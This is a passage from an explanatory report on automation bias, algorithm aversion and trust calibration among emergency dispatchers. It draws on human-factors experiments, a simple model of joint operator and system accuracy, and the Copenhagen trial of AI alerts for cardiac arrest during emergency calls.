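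Dispatch work has nearly all the conditions that lead to complacency. A call-taker may be coaching chest compressions when a risk score appears, and a dispatcher has to follow the queue, the map and the radio. But reducing distractions would not remove the problem entirely. Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading electrocardiograms, and the pathologists had only a single image to examine.

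### Shortcuts, attention and deference

Researchers disagree about why operators follow wrong advice. One explanation is that operators accept the advice to avoid the mental effort of checking it. Another is that their attention is divided, so they never see the contrary evidence. A third is that they see the evidence but assume the system is more likely to be right. In an influential 2010 synthesis, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to excessive trust, which may be unconscious.

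Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without looking at evidence they could easily have consulted. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. The operator who never rereads the son's answers shows the weak form. If she notices the sweating and the aching jaw but decides that the software must have taken them into account, she shows the strong form. A centre that only makes the answers more prominent may help with the weak form but do nothing about the strong one.

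Skitka tested whether people discount evidence they have seen. Two hundred other students read one of three scenarios, about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant, in which a computer contradicted the gauges. The researchers told them how reliable each source was, for example 80% for the computer and 90% for the gauges, and varied these figures from one choice to the next. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. The students had no general preference for the computer when they could see both sources. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't check.

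This is good evidence that the shortcut matters, but the test was easy for the students. They knew exactly how reliable each source was and had no other work to do. Operators rarely know how often their software is right for a particular kind of call, so they can much more easily assume that it is the most reliable source.

The first experiment also provides some evidence for deference. Students who felt that the aid allowed them to offload responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). Effort and deference both appear to have affected a 2025 experiment described in *Bias in the Loop*, in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' emissions reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took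 extra effort, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

Whether faith in the computer or inattention matters more may depend on how hard the advice is to check. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in some of Skitka's earlier work, when the relevant information was easy to reach, believing the computer was superior strongly predicted whether people followed it against the evidence. When the information took more effort to find, that belief mattered much less and attention mattered more. Both situations can arise during one dispatch call. Rereading an answer on the screen takes a second, so an operator who has done so and still accepts a wrong label is probably deferring to the software. Asking a frightened caller the same question again takes time and may upset him, so an operator may skip it even without much faith in the software.

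People also seem to favour action when waiting looks dangerous. In the nuclear scenario, one source indicated that the reactor was overheating and the other that it was fine. Students tended to follow the source that indicated overheating, which meant shutting the reactor down. Their average score, where positive values favour the computer, was 0.36 when the computer indicated overheating and −0.38 when the gauges did. Operators might likewise accept a wrong "high priority" label more readily than a wrong "low priority" one, which would lead to more over-triage than under-triage. However, Skitka did not test dispatchers, and an operator with one ambulance left may see sending it as the dangerous choice.

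Asking operators why they followed or dismissed advice is unlikely to settle the question. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots often "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there but would have fitted the situation. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 trial in which misleading AI advice was associated with nearly half of the errors clinicians made while using AI, though the clinicians denied in interviews that it had misled them. After a bad outcome, a centre would learn more from a record of which screens the operator opened than from asking whether she checked.

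### Why people dismiss good advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's reluctance to use algorithms that predict better than humans. They found that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed human judgement. Prahl and Van Swol reported a similar pattern in 2017, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024).

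High expectations are part of the explanation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that people often expect an algorithm to be almost perfect, then lose trust quickly after an error, whatever its context or severity. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites evidence that people lose confidence faster in an AI system than in a human forecaster when both make the same mistake. This may be because they expect a colleague to learn from the mistake and doubt that software will.

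Visible errors could seriously damage dispatchers' trust in duration forecasts, even if following the forecasts would save time on most calls. Some jobs run far longer than usual, so even a good forecast that a crew will be free in 15 minutes will occasionally be badly wrong. A dispatcher who waited for that crew will remember the 40-minute handover. If she ignores the next forecast and sends a distant ambulance, she may never find out whether waiting would have been better, so she sees the software's mistakes more clearly than her own.

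*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* summarises a systematic review by Burton and colleagues that lists other causes of algorithm aversion. People may feel they have no control over the result, have no incentive to use the advice, or reason in a way that doesn't fit with it. They may also judge a decision by a different standard. For example, a dispatcher who passes over the recommended unit to spare a tired crew is not necessarily averse to computer advice.

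Operators can also dismiss right advice to protect their professional reputation. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models workers who combine an algorithm's signal with private information. The less skilled workers would make better forecasts by following the algorithm, but always following it would reveal that they have little to add. They sometimes override it to look skilled, which is rational in the model. Weitzner offers no data on real workers, but the theory is plausible for a dispatcher whose standing among colleagues depends on knowing the district well.

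Experts and novices also discount advice without rejecting it. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites earlier research which found that people move only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards someone else's, although moving halfway is usually sensible when the advice is independent and well meant. The pathologists moved further than that, as did general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk.

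Discounting advice does more harm when the advice is better. Suppose a dispatcher and the software both have a typical error of 10 minutes when they estimate a handover time, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging the two estimates reduces the typical error to 7.1 minutes, and a dispatcher who gives the software a weight of only 30% still gets 7.6. Now suppose the software's typical error is 5 minutes. The best weight for its estimate is then 80%, which reduces the error to 4.5 minutes. A dispatcher who still gives it 30% has an error of 7.2 minutes, and so gains little from the better software.

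Some experiments, including the one with company forecasts in the previous section, find the opposite of aversion, "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* concludes that these attitudes vary with the context and the individual. *Knowing About Knowing* adds that how researchers describe the human and the algorithm can affect which one people consider more competent. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people tend to be more averse to algorithms for subjective tasks, partly because they think an algorithm will overlook individual circumstances. An operator might therefore trust software's estimate of a driving time but resist its judgement of a psychiatric call.

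### Who is more likely to err

Some evidence suggests that automation bias is mainly a problem for inexperienced people in artificial experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had used online workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. These studies are few, but they are a good reason not to apply the error rates of Skitka's student participants directly to dispatchers.

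However, experience does not consistently protect people from relying too much on automation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, specialists with more years in the field relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided answers. In a mammography study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, though the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. Among pilots, those with more experience made more omission errors.

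These findings may be consistent if "experience" means two different things. Years of reading images help a specialist recognise a wrong answer, while years of flying with a reliable autopilot may teach a pilot that it seldom needs checking. An operator in a dispatch centre could show both effects, becoming better at judging calls but less inclined to check the software. Many call-takers have no clinical training, so they can notice that a label contradicts the caller's answers but may not recognise a set of symptoms that the script doesn't cover.

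Training can help with commission errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs after receiving one of three briefings. Those told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges obeyed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those told they must check obeyed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those taught about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to prevent them, obeyed 2.59.

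None of this training reduced omission errors. A warning to distrust instructions is useful when an instruction appears, but omission errors happen when none does. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference to either kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the experiment in 2000, also found that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds. A coordinator who watches the same screens as the dispatchers may therefore be a weaker safeguard than a centre expects, though one with real authority and clinical knowledge may not behave like the experiment's second person, a student co-pilot doing multiplication problems.

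Telling people that they are accountable doesn't reliably help either. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. A dispatch centre might therefore not get the same result by encouraging its operators to feel accountable.

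Workload affects what a centre can fairly expect of its staff. Janhonen and colleagues warn that constant alerts and checks that feel like rubber-stamping can tire clinicians and make complacency worse. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error may not count as automation bias if an unreasonable workload caused it. If an operator has three callers waiting and no time to open the notes, the problem is staffing, which a course on automation bias won't solve.

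Kahn and colleagues measured how often people follow wrong advice and dismiss right advice in the same task. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and familiarity with AI. Cadets were also almost twice as likely to change their answer when the source of the advice had undergone extensive testing as when testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

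Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The cadets also got 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The adjustment included these practice scores, but the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had far more experience with AI.

Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected right AI advice almost equally often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and to count keeping that answer as a rejection. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials would have included AI advice of any kind. The analysis covers 516. It is still unclear whether training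 that helps people resist wrong advice also makes them reject more right advice.

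## Matching trust to reliability under time pressure

Operators do better if they trust a system about as much as its reliability justifies, which researchers call trust calibration. Training that only made them more sceptical would help them catch wrong advice, but they would also reject some that was correct. Calibration applies to single pieces of advice as well as to the system overall, but judging a single piece usually means checking it, and operators may have only seconds to do so.

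### What trust rests on

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust is an attitude, so it does not always determine whether an operator uses a system. An operator may trust a forecast but have no time to open it, or distrust it but use it because nothing else is available.

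According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine on information about its performance, process and purpose. A dispatcher may trust a forecast of when a crew will finish at the hospital because the forecasts are usually right (performance), because she knows that the software uses recent handovers at the same hospital (process), or because she knows that its designers built it for choosing between ambulances (purpose).

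Trust that has only one of these bases can be fragile. A dispatcher who knows only the software's track record may lose faith in it after a single 40-minute handover that it failed to predict. If she also knows that the software has no information about emergency department queues, she can treat that error as an exception and be more careful on busy nights.

Trusting a system in general is different from knowing when to trust it. Suppose a forecast is close enough to be useful for 90% of handovers by day and 60% at night, with equal numbers of each. It is useful 75% of the time overall, so a dispatcher who always gives it 75% trust matches its average reliability but trusts it too little by day and too much at night. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust follows the particular function or moment. They also describe resolution, which is how far trust moves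 when capability changes. If her trust fell only from 76% by day to 74% at night, its resolution would be poor.

Failing to adjust trust when a system's reliability changes can have serious consequences. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept trusting an automated navigation system after it malfunctioned, and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours.

People who are inclined to trust machines can still trust them appropriately, though. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that people who trust more readily may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

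Ratings of trust are therefore a poor guide to whether people's trust matches a system's reliability. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public to choose locations for patrols with AI advice. Explanations that combined text and graphics raised the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. The officers were a very small sample, divided among four versions of the system, but no type of explanation made trust more appropriate in the larger public sample either.

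An operator might do better knowing how reliable the software is for the case at hand. *Towards Hybrid Intelligent Support Systems for Emergency Call Handling* (Maletzki, Grumbach and colleagues, 2023) proposes showing call-takers a reliability value for each AI conclusion, calculated from experience with similar calls. A call-taker could then see, for example, that the software is usually right about chest pain and often wrong about falls. The idea is untested, and a newly installed version would have no past cases to draw on. Call-takers would also have to notice the value and act on it. The discussion of risk scores for waiting patients covers how dispatchers respond to a confidence marker.

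### Responding to alerts and to silence

Many systems give an alert only occasionally, so operators need to calibrate two responses. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert or recommendation, as when a call-taker asks about breathing again after a cardiac arrest alert. Reliance, in the narrow sense that Joachim Meyer introduced in 2001, means not acting, or not checking, because the system is silent, as when the call-taker moves on to the next question after seeing no alert.

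*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert) as somewhat independent, with different causes. False alarms give operators a reason to hesitate at the next alert, and misses give them a reason to keep checking when there is none. The appropriate level of compliance depends on the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be true, while the appropriate level of reliance depends on how often the absence of an alert means that nothing is wrong.

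These two figures can be far apart for the same system. In Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey's *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, half of the time with an automated aid. In every 60 bags, 30 of which held a weapon, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon. Its overall accuracy was 85%, but its alerts were right 78% of the time and its green "no threat" signals 96%.

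The gap would be far wider for a rare emergency. If an aid with the same error rates screened 1,000 calls, 10 of them cardiac arrests, it would detect nearly all 10 and raise about 264 false alarms, so only 3.5% of its alerts would be correct. A call-taker who started resuscitation at every alert would be trusting the aid far too much. Ignoring every alert would also be a mistake, because a 3.5% chance of an arrest may well justify a quick question about breathing. The alerts that researchers tested in Copenhagen raise the same problem.

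With the luggage aid, people's accuracy on harmless bags fell from about 87% to 83%, while their accuracy on bags with weapons stayed at about 90%, so some people evidently complied with false alarms. People also searched less of each harmless bag with the aid, which suggests that they relied on the green signal too. Rieger and colleagues did not test an aid that mostly missed weapons, so their experiment can't show which type of error does more damage.

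In Skitka's simulated flights, wrong instructions caused more errors than missed events did, but a wrong instruction about a real event is not quite the same as a false alarm.

Researchers can measure these responses more precisely with signal detection theory. It separates sensitivity, which is how well people distinguish danger from safety, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they raise the alarm. An alert should lower the criterion and silence should raise it, by amounts that researchers can calculate from the aid's error rates. An operator whose criterion moves too far is giving the aid too much weight. In the luggage experiment, people with the aid needed less evidence to report a weapon, but their sensitivity was no better.

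### How accurate the operator and the system are together

A simple model shows why knowing when to trust a system matters more than trusting it a lot. Let *m* be how often the system is right. The operator follows its advice at rate *f_r* when it is right and *f_w* when it is wrong. When she does not follow it, she decides for herself, with accuracy *h_r* in the cases where the system is right and *h_w* where it is wrong. Their joint accuracy is:

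*m*[*f_r* + (1 − *f_r*)*h_r*] + (1 − *m*)(1 − *f_w*)*h_w*

When the system is right, the operator gets the right answer either by following it or by reaching the same answer herself. When the system is wrong, she has to depart from its advice and also judge the case correctly. Here are some results for a system that is right 80% of the time and an operator who is right 70% of the time in both kinds of case:

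| What the operator does | *f_r* | *f_w* | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Follows 80% of the time regardless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 78% |
| Always follows | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Follows mostly when it is right | 0.9 | 0.4 | 86% |
| Follows only when it is right | 1 | 0 | 94% |

If an operator follows right and wrong advice equally often, her accuracy is an average of her unaided accuracy and the system's, so it can't exceed the better of the two, whatever share of the advice she follows. The operator who reaches 86% accuracy still accepts 40% of the wrong advice. She gains because rejecting the other 60% adds 8.4 percentage points, while rejecting some right advice loses only 2.4.

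The model may overstate how much the operator adds, because cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. Suppose she is still right 70% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when the system is wrong. If she follows the system's recommendations in the same pattern as before, joint accuracy falls from 86% to 83%. An operator is therefore most valuable when she has information that the software lacks, such as what she hears in a caller's voice. The model also counts all errors equally, which a dispatch centre would not want to do.

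People can tell correct advice from incorrect advice to some extent. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI system's correct predictions more often than its incorrect ones, most clearly among those who saw the prediction without an explanation.

An operator who agrees with the system hasn't necessarily followed it, though. If she never looks at the system and is right 70% of the time, she will agree with its right advice in 70% of cases. To find out whether the advice changed her answer, researchers need to record what she would have answered before she sees it. They can then measure how often she switches to right advice after a wrong first answer, and how often she keeps a right first answer when the advice is wrong. In the model, these two rates are *f_r* and 1 − *f_w*, provided that she never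 abandons a right answer that the system supports.

Many experiments don't record people's answers before showing them the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, selected because they had tried to measure whether people used AI advice appropriately. Only about half used measures based on a first answer, and the review excluded many other studies because they reported only agreement, accuracy or changes of mind. A dispatch centre's logs could easily have the same weakness, because a record that the dispatcher sent the recommended ambulance doesn't show whether she would have sent it anyway.

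### What happens when time is short

Checking advice takes time, while following it takes almost none, so an operator in a hurry is likely to follow more advice, both right and wrong, which raises *f_r* and *f_w* together. In the model, if both rise by the same amount and she is equally accurate whether the system is right or wrong, joint accuracy changes by that amount multiplied by *m* − *h*, the system's accuracy minus her own. For an operator who is right 70% of the time, following 10 percentage points more advice raises joint accuracy by one point if the system is right 80% of the time and lowers it by one point if the system is right 60% of the time.

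In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people search for targets in a simulated drone task. Participants with less time depended more on the automated aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might even stop people from ignoring a good aid, but that would be a poor reason to rush dispatchers.

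Time pressure also makes unaided judgement worse, so advice can become more valuable just as people become less careful with it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. A second-best medicine earned half a point. The AI system scored 70% on average, and its advice was wrong or second-best 40% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a countdown and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

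| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Score without advice | 66% | 51% |
| Score with advice from the start | 77% | 74% |
| Score with advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best: advice from the start | 41% | 59% |
| The same, with advice after a first answer | 36% | 44% |

People without advice lost 15 points under the timer and people with advice lost only three, even though those who saw the advice from the start accepted much more bad advice. In the model, joint accuracy also falls only slightly, from 86% to 82%, if pressure reduces the operator's own accuracy from 70% to 50%, raises *f_r* from 0.9 to 0.95 and raises *f_w* from 0.4 to 0.6. A centre that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the extra errors from bad advice.

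Swaroop and colleagues found that some people consistently accepted bad advice more often than others. The half of participants who accepted it less often scored higher than both the AI and people without advice, with or without a timer, while the other half did not beat both. People's behaviour in the first 10 minutes predicted which half they would be in for the last 10, but their answers to personality questions predicted it poorly.

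In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the timer on in every other shift. The timer did not significantly increase how often people accepted bad advice. One reason may be that people who had worked with the timer kept their faster habits after it disappeared. If operators do the same, they could keep their habits from a busy evening through a quiet night, when they would have time to check the advice.

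Professionals also gave advice more weight when they had less time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists had a time limit for half of the tumour images, and they gave the AI's estimate more weight on those images (0.48) than on the rest (0.41). They did not switch from right to wrong answers more often under pressure, but when they did, they ended up further from the truth, which a count of switches alone would not show. Even so, the AI reduced the overall harm from the time limit.

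In other experiments, pressure made people worse at telling good advice from bad. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that participants under time pressure relied more on AI advice but were less accurate. They were less likely to switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong, or to reject wrong advice when it was right. When the pressure was instead a threat of losing money, participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but did not use the advice any better.

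In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft studied the task most like dispatching. Participants chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation. With 12 seconds instead of 25, they used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. Showing more of the system's reasoning helped under both deadlines but did not remove the harm of the shorter one. Dispatchers often choose a unit in a few seconds, which is less time than even the shorter deadline allowed.

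In an experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, planners who matched missiles to missions used automation more often when they had less time. Their problem-solving strategy did not change significantly, so people under time pressure can use automation more often without handing over the decision.

But time pressure does not always increase dependence. In the luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues gave some people 10 seconds per bag and others five. Accuracy was 90.4% with more time and 83.7% with less, mainly because people in a hurry missed more weapons. The shorter limit did not make them depend more on the aid. The researchers note that earlier experiments had imposed much stronger pressure. Participants in the luggage experiment also had little reason to follow the aid, since they were right 88.3% of the time without it and the aid was right only 85% of the time.

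In Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020), people had either 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect a bag. When the aid gave its advice before people looked, the shorter time hurt performance with or without the aid, but when the advice came afterward, it hurt only those who had no aid. In both arrangements, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2022), a reliable aid removed the harm from time pressure, but people searched less and still did worse than the aid.

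The effect of time pressure may also depend on whether operators lose time before or after the advice appears. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical services, cites research in which people depended more on AI when they had little time to look at the problem before seeing the advice, and evidence that enough time afterwards reduces blind acceptance. But Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which less time beforehand did not consistently increase dependence, and less time afterwards usually reduced it. Both patterns are plausible. A call-taker who has not yet formed a view may accept the advice, whereas one who has already decided may have no time to reconsider, and an average over the whole call would hide this difference.

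### How the model compares with reviews of many experiments

*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) cites earlier meta-analytic work, which combined the results of many studies. In that work, automated systems tended to improve people's performance when they were more than about 70% reliable and to interfere with it when they were less reliable. Monfort warns that this figure is an average over very different studies and needs more examination before anyone applies it to a particular task, which in Monfort's paper was identifying vehicles on a battlefield.

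In the model, a system helps an operator who can't tell good advice from bad only if it is more accurate than she is, so a single accuracy threshold may be misleading. The luggage aid was well above 70% accurate, yet people were right 86.3% of the time with it and 88.3% without it. Swaroop's AI was only 70% accurate but helped people a great deal, especially when the timer had reduced their own accuracy to 51%. To judge whether 80% accuracy is good enough, a dispatch centre would need to know how accurate its operators are without the software, on both busy and quiet shifts.

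Another meta-analysis covers clinical decisions, including reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs. As *Stuck on Suggestions* summarises it, wrong advice from decision support increased the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26%. If that is a relative increase, clinicians who would be wrong 30% of the time on their own would be wrong about 38% of the time with bad advice. In the model, *f_w* would then be only about 0.11, far lower than the rates in Swaroop's puzzles. Clinicians may be better at spotting bad advice in their own field, but Swaroop's figures also include people who reached the same bad answer without help.

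Studies of newer AI systems mostly support the model's implication that people should not follow advice indiscriminately. Swaroop and colleagues, summarising that work, report that recent studies have usually found people with AI advice less accurate than the AI alone, although researchers at first expected them to beat both people and AI working alone. Dispatch could be different, because operators can hear and ask things that the software cannot. The existing research is a weak basis for judging that, because the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed mostly concerned education, business and leisure, and 20 of the 22 tested people without relevant expertise.

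## Alerts that a patient may be in cardiac arrest

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%. A call-taker who recognises the arrest can send the fastest response and coach the caller through chest compressions until the crew arrives. An arrest is hard to recognise over the phone because the caller is never the patient and may mistake dying gasps for normal breathing. According to slides from Region Hovedstaden, the authority for the Danish capital region, about 1,300 people there have a cardiac arrest each year, and in about 230 cases nobody realises it during the call.

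The region's ambulance service worked with Corti, a local start-up, on software that monitors emergency calls and alerts the call-taker to a possible cardiac arrest. The service then tested the alerts on live calls in a randomised trial.

### From speech to an alert

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an assessment by outside experts and the project's leaders, describes how the system works. A neural network transcribes the call. A second model estimates the probability of an arrest from all the text so far and updates it every second. When the probability passes a fixed threshold, an alert appears on the call-taker's main screen. For example, the probability rises if the caller answers that the patient is unconscious and rises again if the caller mentions blue lips, and the two together are enough to trigger an alert.

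MedPath's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, a copy of the trial's registration, gives the alert's wording as "Suspect cardiac arrest". The alert came with no explanation, and the system never indicated that a patient was not in arrest.

The designers made the system ignore background noise, even though this meant it could miss gasping, a strong sign of cardiac arrest. In an earlier version, passing buses and scraping chairs sounded too much like gasps and set off many false alerts. The system also worked less well for callers who had a strong dialect or spoke no Danish, whereas some call-takers could switch to English or German.

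The software analyzes text from both sides of the conversation, so the call-taker's questions affect the probability it calculates. Zicari and colleagues warn that a call-taker who suspects an arrest may steer the conversation in a way that leads the software to detect one. An alert may therefore sometimes just confirm what the call-taker already suspects, so it is not a fully independent second opinion.

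### Results on recorded calls

Early publicity was very favourable. The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) reported that Copenhagen's call-takers recognised about 73% of cardiac arrests and that the software could detect 95%.

The published results were lower. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned an arrest. The model detected 84.1% of the arrests (its sensitivity), compared with 72.5% for the call-takers who had handled the calls. It correctly raised no alert for 97.3% of the other calls (its specificity), compared with 98.8% for the call-takers. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the call-takers.

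The model and the call-takers mostly missed the same patients. Both recognised 655 of the arrests, only the model recognised 117, only the call-takers recognised 10, and neither recognised 136. In the 117 calls where only the model recognised the arrest, the caller was more often unable to reach the patient, and the call-taker more often failed to ask about consciousness.

The researchers acknowledged an important weakness in these results. The model gave its prediction at the end of each recording, when it is too late to help the caller. And since no call-taker saw an alert, the study could not show whether call-takers would act on one.

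### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested the same model on live calls from September 2018 to the end of 2019. All of the centre's call-takers, about 65 nurses and paramedics, took part. They had a one-hour training session, then a one-month pilot in which every alert appeared.

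During the trial, a computer program randomly showed or hid each eligible alert. The software also recorded the time of hidden alerts, so the researchers could compare similar calls with and without a visible alert. Call-takers could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, the protocol required them to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. According to Zicari and colleagues, call-takers were also instructed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing.

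The centre received 226,130 calls, but its servers were too small to handle them all, so the model processed only 169,049. It raised an alert on 5,847 of these. Some of the calls with alerts were ineligible, for example because the alert came only after the call-taker had put the caller on hold to consult a physician. The alert was shown in 2,581 of the remaining 5,242 calls and hidden in the other 2,661.

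After randomisation, the researchers excluded 4,588 of these calls, which left 654 arrests. In 4,283 of the excluded calls the alert was false, meaning that the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no matching arrest. The other 305 included repeat calls about the same patient, arrests that began in front of an ambulance crew, and calls in which somebody had started resuscitation before ringing.

The exclusions after randomisation seem unlikely to have seriously biased the trial, because an alert could hardly change whether a patient was in arrest or whether a call was a repeat, and so could hardly affect which cases remained. But because of the exclusions, the main results cover only true alerts. The published results don't compare how call-takers handled calls with visible and hidden false alerts, so they don't show whether visible alerts led to needless responses.

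| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% | .15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min | .90 |
| Call-taker started resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% | .47 |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min | .82 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The P value for the difference in recognition was .15, which means that a difference at least that large would occur about 15% of the time if the alerts had no effect.

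Recognition rates in the trial were above 90%, whereas call-takers recognised only 77.5% of all the arrests that the model processed. The rates were higher in the trial because it included only arrests that had triggered an alert. This excluded the arrests that the model missed, which tended to be difficult for call-takers too.

### Why most alerts were false

Of the 169,049 calls that the model processed, 1,110 concerned a confirmed arrest, or about 0.66%. The model's sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity was 97.4%, almost the same as on the recordings. These three figures are enough to work out how often an alert was right:

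| | Arrest | No arrest | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| No alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
| All calls | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

The model detected 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests, which is about 944. It also raised a false alert on 2.6% of the 167,939 other calls, which is about 4,366. The positive predictive value is therefore 944 / 5,310, or 17.8%. In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *b* the share of calls that are arrests (the base rate), it is:

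*sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

Because so few calls involve an arrest, a small change in specificity has a large effect on the share of alerts that are correct. The call-takers' specificity was 99.6%, only 2.2 percentage points higher than the model's, and 55.8% of the arrests they suspected were real. The model would have needed a specificity of about 99.4% for half of its alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity.

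### When an alert is worth heeding

A simple rule shows when to act on an alert that is probably false. Let *p* be the chance that the patient is in arrest, *L* the harm from missing an arrest, and *R* the harm from a needless response. Responding is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as:

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*)

If the chance of cardiac arrest is 17.8%, a call-taker should respond as long as missing an arrest is more than 4.6 times as bad as responding needlessly, and few people would dispute that it is.

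But that percentage includes many calls in which the call-taker would have recognised the arrest anyway. It is more important to know how often the alert is right when it would change the decision. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if call-takers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 in the group with visible alerts and 32 in the other. They would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 patients who were not in arrest and had received something less.

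Only 54 of the 1,573 alerts that would have changed something were true (3.4%), or about 28 needless responses for each extra arrest found. By this measure, a full response to every alert is worthwhile only if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as a needless response.

It may well be. The extra responses, about three a day, would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. Most would probably do little harm unless they took the last free ambulance. Prolonged, needless chest compressions can also break ribs, but a conscious patient is likely to object well before that happens.

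Recognising an arrest also doesn't guarantee that the patient will live, since fewer than 10% generally survive. If early recognition raised a patient's chance of survival from 10% to 20%, recognising the 54 extra arrests would save about five more people, with about 280 needless responses for each additional survivor. This calculation leaves out any benefit from recognising the other 600 arrests a little sooner.

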